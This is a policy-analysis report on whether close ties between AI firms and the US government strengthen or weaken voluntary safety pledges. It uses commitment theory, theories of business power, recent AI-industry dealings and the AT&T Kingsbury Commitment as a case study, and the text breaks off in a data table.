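# How close ties between AI firms and governments change the credibility of safety pledges

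## What makes a safety pledge believable

A safety pledge is a firm's public promise, not required by law, to limit a danger from its product. Firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make such pledges while they sell to governments, depend on them for permits and chips, and submit models to them for testing. Such ties form a firm-state partnership, a lasting exchange in which a government gives a firm contracts, permits, protection or access in return for capability, information or cooperation. Do these partnerships make safety pledges harder or easier to abandon? The question became pressing in 2026 because six US companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, then agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with every promise still voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

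President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Only the signatories' own convictions, their reputations, or their other dealings with the government can therefore hold them to their word.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes commitment from credibility. An actor makes a commitment by ensuring that it cannot back out, or would be worse off if it did. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A firm may bind itself in a way that nobody can observe, or be trusted without having bound itself. Both commitment and credibility matter for safety pledges, because others can rely on a credible commitment when breaking it would leave the firm worse off than keeping it.

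### What AI firms promise

The most common pledge is to test a model before release. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would use internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledge left out how the results would affect the decision to release. A company could therefore run the tests, find a danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

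Firms also pledge to guard their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This pledge is very hard for outsiders to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence, and they averaged 17% on weight security. A score that low could mean that their security is weak or only that they disclose little about it.

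A firm may also promise to limit use by ruling out certain applications, such as some kinds of weapon or surveillance, for every customer. The government may itself be the customer that wants the forbidden use. Finally, a firm may promise to stop training a model or hold back its release once the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. This pledge could put the firm at the greatest disadvantage, because rivals who made no such promise can carry on.

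These promises may be weak, but much depends on them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories as the governance mechanism actually in operation for the most capable AI systems.

### Why a sincere promise may still fail

A firm can make a safety pledge sincerely and still break it later, because the pledge may be time-inconsistent. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analyzed this problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

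Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it would like people to believe that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better choice. People can see this in advance, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The government wants to promise inventors a monopoly to encourage inventions, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

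The formal version needs only two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂ and public decisions x₁ and x₂. The public chooses x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ will be. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already fixed, so a government that picks the best π₂ at that point ignores the influence π₂ had on x₁. A government planning at the start would have taken that influence into account. The two choices of π₂ are the same only if expectations about π₂ never affected x₁, or if the change in x₁ made no difference to the outcome the government cares about. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future at every step and still ends up with a worse result, because nothing makes the later decision-maker count the effect of earlier expectations.

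An AI firm's pledge looks much like the patent case. Before release, the pledge helps the firm recruit researchers, reassure customers and persuade legislators that they can wait. Once those people have acted on it, the firm already has the benefit of their trust, and holding back a finished model would cost it revenue. The analogy is imperfect because a firm expects to make more promises and will want people to believe those too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) nevertheless concludes that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement, even if it wants to, because shareholders may press it to cut corners. This is too strong as a universal rule, since a firm with a long future and an attentive public has some reason to keep its word without being forced. The history of royal borrowing, discussed below, suggests that this reason may not be enough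 under pressure.

### Tying one's own hands

One way to make a promise believable is to remove the promiser's choice to break it later. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

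Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The bet therefore only moves the negotiation to the third party, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less willing to deal. A buyer who wants to be truly bound should bet with many people, so that gathering them all to negotiate a release is too expensive. When the third party is a government agency, this weakness becomes the main worry about safety pledges, because someone who wants the firm released from its promise may only need to persuade the agency.

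Unlike bargaining tactics of this kind, which work against an opponent, a promise benefits a partner, and it needs somebody with the power to enforce it. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue, for example, would struggle to borrow money. A voluntary pledge to the public usually gives nobody a contract to sue on. Enforcement then depends on the company's reputation, which works only if people can see both the pledge and whether the company kept it.

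Schelling advised tying a bargain to something visible when performance is hard to observe, as an employer does by paying a salesman for sales rather than effort. The December deadlines do this, since it is far easier to check whether a firm has hired an auditor by 31 December than whether its models are safe. But a firm can meet the deadline and do little else, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Vague wording makes a pledge even easier to escape, because the firm can reinterpret it and deny having broken it.

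Economists use the word "hostage" for something a promiser would forfeit by breaking a promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business dealings and tied it to irreversible, specialised investments made to support an exchange. A data centre built to one government's secret specifications would be an example, since it is worth much less to any other customer. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a simple condition for when a hostage works. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust and receive R or abuse it and receive a larger sum, T. If the second player has put up a hostage worth K to him, he will honour the trust when K is greater than T − R. If he would receive 50 for honesty and 80 for cheating, any hostage worth more than 30 is enough.

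Raub's simple model assumes that a player who cheats always loses the hostage. In practice, whoever holds the hostage can decide whether to impose that loss. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it, because carrying it out would hurt them both. For example, a government that cancels a contract with an AI company punishes the company but also loses what it supplies.

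### When the enforcer can also forgive

Kings had a similar problem convincing creditors that they would repay. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that a ruler can become believable either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that leave no room to break agreements. They found very few examples of the first. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to protect his reputation by repaying, but he cares much less about future loans when his survival is in doubt.

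England's Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, used threats to get loans and repaid them late. They did not repay the 1617 loan of just under £100,000 until 1628. Their treatment of the law is more relevant to safety pledges. They sold "dispensations", which allowed a named person to ignore a particular law, and they dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

After the revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans, Parliament gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer sack judges at will. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in the next nine years. North and Weingast read this as a sign that lenders trusted the new institutions. The rise is good evidence for that, but other changes could also have contributed. Parliament agreed to supply enough tax revenue to put the government on a sound footing, which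 could have made lenders more willing to lend, and the new king had a major war against France to pay for, which could have made the Crown more eager to borrow.

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, uses property rights to explain the general difficulty. A government strong enough to enforce these rights is also strong enough to take them away. The essay proposes branches and levels of government that can punish one another, but notes that copying a constitution does not guarantee success. Liberia essentially copied the American constitution and got neither limited government nor growth.

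A government with the power to enforce an AI firm's safety pledge can also excuse the firm from keeping it. Officials who can withhold contracts, permits or chips could punish a firm severely for breaking its pledge, but they can also ignore the breach or ask the firm to commit it. A waiver is a government's decision, open or tacit, to release a firm from its pledge or to leave a breach unpunished.

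### A test for whether a pledge will hold

These ideas fit into one inequality. A firm keeps its pledge if

p × (1 − w) × L > C + D

Here p is the chance that somebody sees a breach, w is the chance that the government waives the punishment, and L is the firm's loss if it is punished. C is the cost of keeping the pledge, and D is what the government offers the firm to drop it. The left side is the expected penalty for a breach, since the firm loses L only if somebody sees the breach and the government doesn't waive the punishment. The right side is what the firm gains by breaking the pledge, since it saves C and receives D. When w and D are zero and p is 1, this reduces to Raub's condition, with L as the hostage.

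The inequality and its numbers are this report's own illustration and are not based on data. Suppose keeping the pledge costs 100 and the punishment would cost 500.

| Situation | p | w | D | Expected penalty | Gain from breaking | Does the pledge hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No partnership | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 100 | Yes |
| Partner wants the pledge kept | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 360 | 100 | Yes, by a wider margin |
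| Partner does not care | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 75 | 100 | No |
| Partner offers 200 for dropping it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 200 | 75 | 300 | No, by a long way |

The partner that wants the pledge kept makes it more credible, even though it sometimes forgives a breach, because its inspectors see much more. But detection is not always enough. At p = 0.5, the pledge fails once w reaches 0.6, and even if every breach is sure to be noticed, it fails once w reaches 0.8.

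The table holds L fixed, which favours the sceptics of partnership, because a firm with large government contracts has more to lose. If those contracts doubled L to 1,000, the expected penalty under the indifferent partner would rise to 150 and the pledge would hold again. But a government with large contracts may also need the firm more, and so be more willing to forgive it. That need is the source of what political scientists call structural power, the influence a firm has without lobbying.

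The inequality omits two factors that would make pledges more credible. Some executives would keep a pledge at a loss because they believe in it, and researchers who joined a firm for its principles may leave when it drops them. No one outside the firm will know p or w with much precision either. The inequality is still useful for deciding what to look for in a real case: who could see a breach, who could punish it, who could waive the punishment, and what the state wanted.

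### Independent checks and two rival hypotheses

Schelling's advice to bet with many people suggests that when a government agency might forgive its partner firm for breaking a pledge, independent checks can help. An independent check is a person or body that can detect or punish a breach without the consent of the firm or the agency. A court or a journalist with a source inside the firm may qualify, but an auditor who reports only to the firm and can be dismissed by it does not.

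A check deters more if it can punish breaches as well as detect them. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, holds that accountability requires observable conduct, a body that can demand a justification, and consequences that the body can impose. A journalist who exposes a breach raises p, but w still applies if the only penalty is one the partner can waive. A court can add a separate penalty of its own. Suppose it would discover a breach half the time and impose an extra 300, and that no agency could stop it. This adds 150 to the expected penalty, so the firm with an indifferent partner now faces an expected penalty of 225 against a gain of 100, and keeps its pledge. The firm that could collect 200 for dropping the pledge faces the same 225 against a gain of 300, and still breaks it. The court's penalty would have to exceed 450 to make that firm keep its pledge.

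There are two rival views of the overall effect of partnership. The lock-in hypothesis is that partnership binds firms to their pledges, because officials who work closely with a firm see more of what it does and control more of what it needs. This raises p and L in the inequality. The release hypothesis is that partnership frees firms from their pledges, because a government that depends on a firm is reluctant to punish it and may want it to do what it promised not to do. This raises w and D.

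All four quantities can rise together, so the hypotheses differ on which pair usually outweighs the other. If lock-in dominates, firms close to the government should keep pledges that require sacrifice longer than more distant firms do, and should suffer when they break them. If release dominates, close firms' pledges should last about as long as the government finds them convenient. A pledge that requires almost no sacrifice is poor evidence for either hypothesis. The useful evidence comes from cases where keeping the pledge came to require a large sacrifice and the government had to choose between enforcing it and getting what it wanted from the firm.

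## How business and government gain power over each other

A government may leave a broken safety pledge unpunished because the firm asked it to, or because officials fear that punishment would hurt the economy. A firm uses instrumental power when it gets its way through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donations and the exchange of staff. It has structural power when officials protect its interests without being asked because they depend on it. AI firms have both kinds of power, but they also need things that only the government can give them.

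### Why officials anticipate what investors want

Pluralists, as an article in The Public Interest describes them, see business as one interest group among many, with power that varies with public opinion, the economy and the strength of its rivals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had been a pluralist himself, but in *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that business has a "privileged position" that other groups cannot match. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, set out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

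1. Private firms decide where, when and how much to invest.
2. They invest only if they expect a profit.
3. Their investment supplies most of the jobs and wages that citizens live on.
4. Citizens blame politicians when jobs and wages fall.
5. Politicians therefore avoid policies that they expect to make investment less profitable.

Nobody has to organise this pressure, because it comes from the separate decisions of thousands of firms. Lindblom compared the market to a prison, since a government that threatens profits soon suffers for it. Governments cannot order firms to invest, so they offer subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and publicly funded research, according to a July 1978 review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer added that Mobil Oil had paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's arguments, which suggests that at least one company did not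 rely on structural power alone.

The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxist premises in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", a 1977 essay that also appears in Block's *Revising state theory* (1987). Block disagreed with the many Marxists who believed that capitalists consciously direct the state, and thought that most capitalists understand their own profits but have little idea of what the wider system needs. The people who run the government serve business anyway, whatever their politics, because they need the economy to grow. A shrinking economy reduces what the state can tax and borrow and turns the public against whoever is in office, which gives investors a collective veto over policy.

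Block illustrated the veto with a reforming left-wing government, drawing on cases including Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators sell the currency as soon as the government wins the election, because they expect inflation. If the government presses on, it has to control prices, imports and the movement of money. Owners then stop investing, unemployment rises, and the government gives up its reforms or falls. Block called direct influence on officials "the icing on the cake" and considered conspiracies against the government superfluous, though they may well exist.

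The same reasoning applies to an official who learns that an AI firm has broken a safety pledge. If the official believes a penalty would delay a large data centre, the breach may go unpunished even if the firm never contacts the official. This makes structural power hard to prove, because inaction looks the same from outside whether the official fears for the investment, doesn't care about the pledge, or thinks the breach was trivial.

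### What lobbying adds

Structural power can rule out a policy, but it is too crude to determine a policy's details. Hacker and Pierson describe it as a signal to officials that investment may fall, which still leaves them to work out what would keep it up. A firm that wants a particular exemption or wording has to ask for it, which takes instrumental power.

Firms' requests to government work best when few people are paying attention. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2010) summed up his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. He studied the rules on who may buy and control companies in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but interest few other people. On such questions, politicians defer to committees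 of experts, many of them appointed by firms. When voters start to care, politicians have to consider what they want.

Public attention doesn't always hurt business. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviews newer research on politics that draws more public attention. Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, yet they helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. The associations were united, and the press took up their argument.

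Culpepper's finding implies that obscure safety pledges are most at risk of being weakened. Voters can easily understand a promise not to help with mass surveillance, but few could say whether a company has weakened its rules for protecting model weights, which it can do by revising a policy document on a busy news day.

Stated positions can also mislead anyone judging who won a fight over a pledge. Hacker and Pierson warn that a group's stated position may be only the best result it thinks it can get. An AI firm may endorse a voluntary accord because it fears a law, even though it would prefer no rules at all. Critics may win stronger wording in the accord after firms have already kept binding law off the agenda. Counting victories over the wording would then make the critics look powerful even though they had lost the larger contest over binding law.

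### When governments overrule business

Market economies differ widely in how they tax and regulate, which is hard to explain if investors hold a veto. Governments also regularly adopt policies that most firms oppose. Lindblom's critics replied that even if the market constrains governments, it leaves them a lot of room to choose their policies.

Hacker and Pierson accept the point but keep the theory, arguing that structural power varies. The threat of disinvestment influences officials only if they believe it, and it is more believable from a firm that can easily move than from one that has sunk its money into a site. Structural power also depends on the policy. Some policies barely affect profits, and others help some firms at the expense of others, so investors send mixed signals.

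Their evidence comes from the history of the US welfare state. Before the 1930s, the states made most social policy, and their leaders feared that employers would leave for a cheaper state. During the Great Depression, the federal government took over these decisions. Employers could not leave the country as easily, so they had to rely on lobbying in a hostile climate, and they failed to stop the Social Security Act. Block had already named depressions, major wars and post-war reconstruction as periods when the veto fails. In a depression there is little investment left to lose, and in a war military production keeps the economy busy.

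Block's wartime exception doesn't fit AI well. Officials who speak of an AI race with China claim extra powers, as Block would expect. But while the state can order shells and ships, it relies on private investors to fund the largest AI models. Talk of national security could therefore give AI firms more structural power.

Structural power depends on what officials believe as much as on what firms would do. It has no effect unless policymakers expect a reform to harm investment, according to Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America*, and even expert economists may disagree about whether it will. Such a disagreement arose over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that eight Democratic members of Congress warned the governor about the bill's effect on the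 state's "innovation economy". The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, answered that it covered any developer doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by leaving the state. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, so it is unclear how much the fear of losing investment alone contributed to the veto.

Bank rescues during the 2008 financial crisis are a cleaner comparison, because every government involved faced a powerful financial industry. They show that structural power depends on how much each side needs the other. HSBC had a strong position with the British government because Britain was a fairly small part of its business. Large, healthy American banks depended on the American market, so they could not credibly defy their regulators. As a result, American taxpayers shared some of the gains from the rescue.

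Woll (2016) found that differences in lobbying could not explain why some countries' bailouts were more generous to banks. Banks had the most power when they collectively did nothing and left the government to stabilise the economy alone. Where they felt obliged to take part in a joint rescue, the public paid less. If AI firms resembled banks in this respect, the government would have the most trouble enforcing a pledge that all the firms had quietly stopped keeping.

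Governments can also divide an industry. When it became clear that Britain would impose harsh reforms after the crisis, each large bank looked after itself. Culpepper suggests that states can use such rivalry to play firms off against one another. Hungary punished foreign banks with heavy taxes while still courting the German carmakers its growth relied on.

### Corporatism and capture

Firms and officials often meet directly, though they can gain power over each other without doing so. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), the political scientist Philippe Schmitter defined corporatism as a system in which the state recognises or licenses a limited number of interest groups. Each group has a monopoly on representing its part of society, and in exchange accepts some control over its choice of leaders and its demands. The state makes or carries out policy together with these groups.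 National wage bargaining between employers and unions is the usual example.

Streeck and Schmitter (1985) described a related arrangement, "private interest government", in which an association of firms polices its own members for a public purpose, for instance by setting quality standards and expelling firms that ignore them. They thought this needed a strong state ready to step in if the association failed, because they didn't expect firms to police themselves out of goodwill.

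Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome. The state can give an industry benefits it can't secure for itself, such as subsidies or protection from new competitors. Such a favour may be worth millions to each firm and cost each citizen a few dollars, so the firms organise and the citizens don't bother. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers, a strong lobby, owned many trucks.

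A regulator who meets the same six companies every month could be part of any of these arrangements. Telling them apart requires knowing what the public gets from the meetings and whether the companies give up anything they wanted to keep.

The corporatist argument that pledges can last starts from repeated bargaining. Take the earlier figures of 50 for honesty and 80 for cheating, and suppose that the government answers a breach with a law that leaves the firm only 20 in every later round. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to the next round's income compared with this round's. Permanent honesty is then worth 50/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

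δ ≥ (80 − 50)/(80 − 20) = 0.5

A milder law that left the firm 45 a round would raise the threshold to about 0.86. If the government did nothing, the firm could collect 80 every round, and honesty would never be the more profitable choice, however patient the firm was.

Pledges are also more likely to hold when few firms sign them. Six signatories can watch one another far more easily than six hundred could, and each knows that its own breach might end the arrangement for all. But if a firm believes that the next model will decide who wins the whole market, it will care little about what happens afterward, and the threat of a future law will do much less to deter it.

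The threat to legislate also has to stay believable, and in the United States it faded after 2023. The AI Now Institute recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. It argues that the industry's support for rules declined as political power shifted towards deregulation. On the corporatist argument, this is what should happen once the state withdraws its threat. The institute is an opponent of the industry, though, and a company can sincerely favour regulation and still dislike a particular bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

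*Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020) argues that when the state hands public functions to firms, the firms gain power that is neither structural nor instrumental, because over time the state gets locked into relying on them. The AI Now Institute sees the beginnings of this in the US and British AI safety institutes, which developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Officials may have had little choice, since the companies had much of the expertise. But a government is badly placed to accuse a firm of a breach if it needs that firm's help to define what counts as one.

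AI pledges also have no equivalent of the unions that employers bargained with under classic corporatism. Those unions had their own members and money, could strike, and could complain loudly if employers broke a deal. Only companies signed the White House accord, and no organised body with comparable leverage represents the people an unsafe model would harm.

### What the US government needs from AI firms

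Economic growth is the most obvious source of business's power over government. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software equalled about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without that investment, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

The 92% figure overstates the dependence because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that goes on imports, the purchase adds only $30 to US output. Furman also noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. Even so, structural power works through what officials believe, and a president who reads that one industry supplies nearly all the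 growth may act as if that were true.

Stargate, a data-centre venture, shows how the promise of investment brings firms and the state together. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025 and planned to spend $500 billion of private money over four years. President Trump presented the project as a triumph for the country and offered to use emergency declarations to help it get electricity. By September 2025 the partners had plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

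A finished data centre gives its owner much less leverage than a planned one, because the owner can't move it. Hacker and Pierson's point about immobile assets suggests that an AI firm's structural power rests mainly on what it has yet to build. That power hardly weakens as long as the industry keeps announcing larger projects, but it would weaken considerably if spending slowed.

The government also needs the firms' products. *Infrastructural Capture*, an analysis by the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that the United States increasingly relies on the clouds, platforms and data of a few companies to carry out essential state functions. Any penalty that interrupted a firm's service would directly hurt the officials who use its systems for their own work.

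The government may not need any particular firm. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of its chips, meaning that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses, but she quickly withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, the most capable in existence, and that others would replace any that failed. If he was right, the government can do without any single developer, and most of the structural power belongs to the industry as a whole.

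AI firms also use instrumental power, through lobbying and election spending. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry also funds the opposing side, but with much less money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

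### What AI firms need from the government

The US government can decide where AI companies and their suppliers may sell. In April 2025 it required Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government got 25%.

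These deals changed the government's incentives. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but an official who refuses a licence for that reason now also turns down revenue. At a 25% share, the government receives $250 million from every $1 billion of sales. Critics questioned whether the payments were legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government has since extended export controls beyond chips to AI models, with a directive covering Anthropic's models.

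Procurement gives the government limited direct leverage over AI firms. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, a small amount for companies with billions in revenue. Losing one would do more damage if other customers took it as a warning.

Governments also help AI firms get land and electricity, which are hard to replace. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres, and Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for such projects. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list the ways governments and AI firms strengthen or weaken each other, and count cutting a firm off from the grid or from chips among a government's strongest means of pressure. Cutting off electricity would be difficult in the United States because private utilities own much of the grid, state commissions regulate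 them, and switching off a data centre would also harm every customer who relies on it.

Singh and Reuel mainly argue that states and AI firms are often partners, so one can gain power without the other losing it. Their framework lists mechanisms without measuring them, and they acknowledge that it is often unclear whether companies weaken states on purpose. It is still a useful correction to the view that states and firms simply compete for power. For example, a permit that speeds up a data centre gives the firm computing power and the president an investment to announce, and neither has much reason to risk the deal over a safety pledge.

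### The government as a shareholder

Ownership would tie government and business together more tightly than a permit does. The clearest precedent is the US government's August 2025 agreement to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. As part of the deal, it also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms that had protected taxpayers on an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

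In June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in AI developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's own offer at 1 to 5% and said the company's talks with White House officials went back more than a year. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

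OpenAI proposed giving away a 5% stake to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over whether Americans should share in the profits, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*. Sharing profits with the public is a reasonable answer to the complaint about profits, but it doesn't make the models safer. If it also reduces the pressure over risks, OpenAI will have gained some leniency on safety in exchange for shares.

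A 5% government stake in an AI firm would add little to the government's financial interest in the firm. Federal corporation tax already takes 21% of taxable profits, and the stake would add 5% of the remaining 79%, for a total of about 25%. If a government would overlook a broken safety pledge in order to protect its revenue, corporation tax already gives it most of its reason to do so. The political effect could be greater, because few voters think of corporation tax as an investment, but everyone could see a public fund's balance fall on the day a regulator delayed a model.

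A government stake could also help enforce pledges if it came with a board seat or a right to inspect safety records. The government got no board seat with its stake in Intel, and a 5% holding would not normally bring one.

### What each theory predicts about pledges

| Theory | When a pledge should last | What would count against the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural power | When enforcing it would not slow investment or cost the state a product it needs | The state punishes a firm that it cannot replace, at great cost to itself |
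| Quiet politics | While voters understand the issue and follow it | Obscure pledges outlast famous ones |
| Corporatism | While a few firms expect to keep bargaining with a state that would otherwise legislate | Costly pledges survive after the threat of a law has gone |
| Capture | When it burdens competitors more than the firms that made it | Established firms keep a costly pledge that their competitors escape |

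The theories agree about many cases, and all of them expect trouble for a pledge that is expensive, obscure and not backed by the threat of a law. They disagree most about a pledge that becomes a rule. Corporatists would say the state's threat had worked, while Stigler would ask whether smaller competitors could afford to comply.

Lindblom and Block mostly had in mind firms that want freedom from a rule and officials who would like to impose it. With AI pledges, a firm may instead want to keep a promise, perhaps not to build a certain weapon, that the government wants it to drop. Structural power then protects the pledge, because a government that cannot find another supplier has to accept the refusal. A firm that the state can't replace, unlike one it can, is free to break the pledges that officials like and to keep the ones they dislike.

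If Sacks was right that other developers would fill the gap left by any one of them, a single US developer would probably find it hard to insist on a pledge that the government opposes. But the government would probably have trouble punishing the developers if they all broke a pledge at once.

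## Telephone companies: AT&T's promises to regulators and to customers

For much of the twentieth century, the US government had no realistic substitute for the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T and the local companies it controlled formed the Bell System, which came to run most American telephones and did a great deal of military work. In 1913 AT&T promised the Justice Department that it would stop buying its competitors, and officials wanted it to keep that promise, at least for a while. AT&T also had a duty to keep its customers' calls private, but after the attacks of September 2001 officials wanted help from the company that would breach this duty.

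### A letter to avoid a lawsuit

Bell's main patents expired in the early 1890s, and thousands of independent companies then set up telephone exchanges. The rival systems did not connect, so a business that wanted to reach everyone in town had to pay for two telephones. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, wanted a single national system and began buying the independents. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) reports that by the end of 1913 AT&T faced lawsuits in almost every state and a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest. The Postmaster General was also campaigning for the government to take over the long-distance lines.

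On 19 December 1913, AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent Attorney General James McReynolds the letter now called the Kingsbury Commitment. In it, AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. *Monopolization*, a chapter of a legal treatise, adds that AT&T agreed to submit purchases already under way to the Justice Department.

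Accounts differ on how strictly AT&T agreed to limit its purchases of rivals. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes a promise not to buy a rival if the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator, objected. Mueller describes an outright ban. His version fits later events better, since AT&T and the independents kept asking the Justice Department for exceptions.

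President Wilson took the letter as a sign of goodwill, and in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913) he found it "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" to accept competition. George Perkins, a former partner in the bank J.P. Morgan, objected to settling such cases by private negotiation. In the Jane Addams Digital Edition's *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), he said that business could not rest on "the personal views of succeeding administrations". Perkins thought telephone competition wasteful and would have disliked almost any settlement meant to restore it, but he was right that this one was weak, because officials who had accepted a promise by letter could relax it just as informally. The Justice Department began relaxing it in 1914, the year McReynolds left for the Supreme Court.

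### What AT&T kept

AT&T did sell its Western Union shares. The sale was costly because, as Mueller notes, running telephone and telegraph lines together had brought important savings. It was also easy to check, because AT&T either owned the shares or did not.

The long-distance promise did very little for the independent companies. It applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and about 95% of calls went to places closer than that. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, two to three times the surcharge that state commissions usually set. Its customers could then call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent took up the offer. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo, asked AT&T for a two-way connection in 1914. Kingsbury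 refused, and Hubbell's complaint to the Justice Department achieved nothing.

A court got much better terms from AT&T three months after the letter. The decree in *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, which settled the Pacific Northwest suit in the US District Court for the District of Oregon, ordered Bell's Pacific company to connect certain rivals at substantially the rates its own customers paid. In Seattle, Tacoma and Bellingham, Bell's operators had to ask callers which long-distance company they wanted, and the rivals could station an employee to listen in and check. Bell's company also had 90 days to sell its shares in a competing long-distance firm to a buyer the court approved. After the city of Spokane granted the Pacific company a franchise that August, the court dropped a requirement to sell a stake in the rival exchange there, but AT&T had to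 get that change from a judge, on the public record.

The ban on buying competitors mattered most, and the Justice Department gradually gave it up. According to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*, the Attorney General's 1914 annual report allowed competing local exchanges to merge, even into a Bell company. In 1917 the department let AT&T buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. The same history reproduces AT&T's own figures for telephones bought from and sold to companies outside the Bell System, which come to the following in thousands:

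| Year | Bought (thousands) | Sold (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1912 | 136 | 43 |
| 1913 | 19 | 17 |
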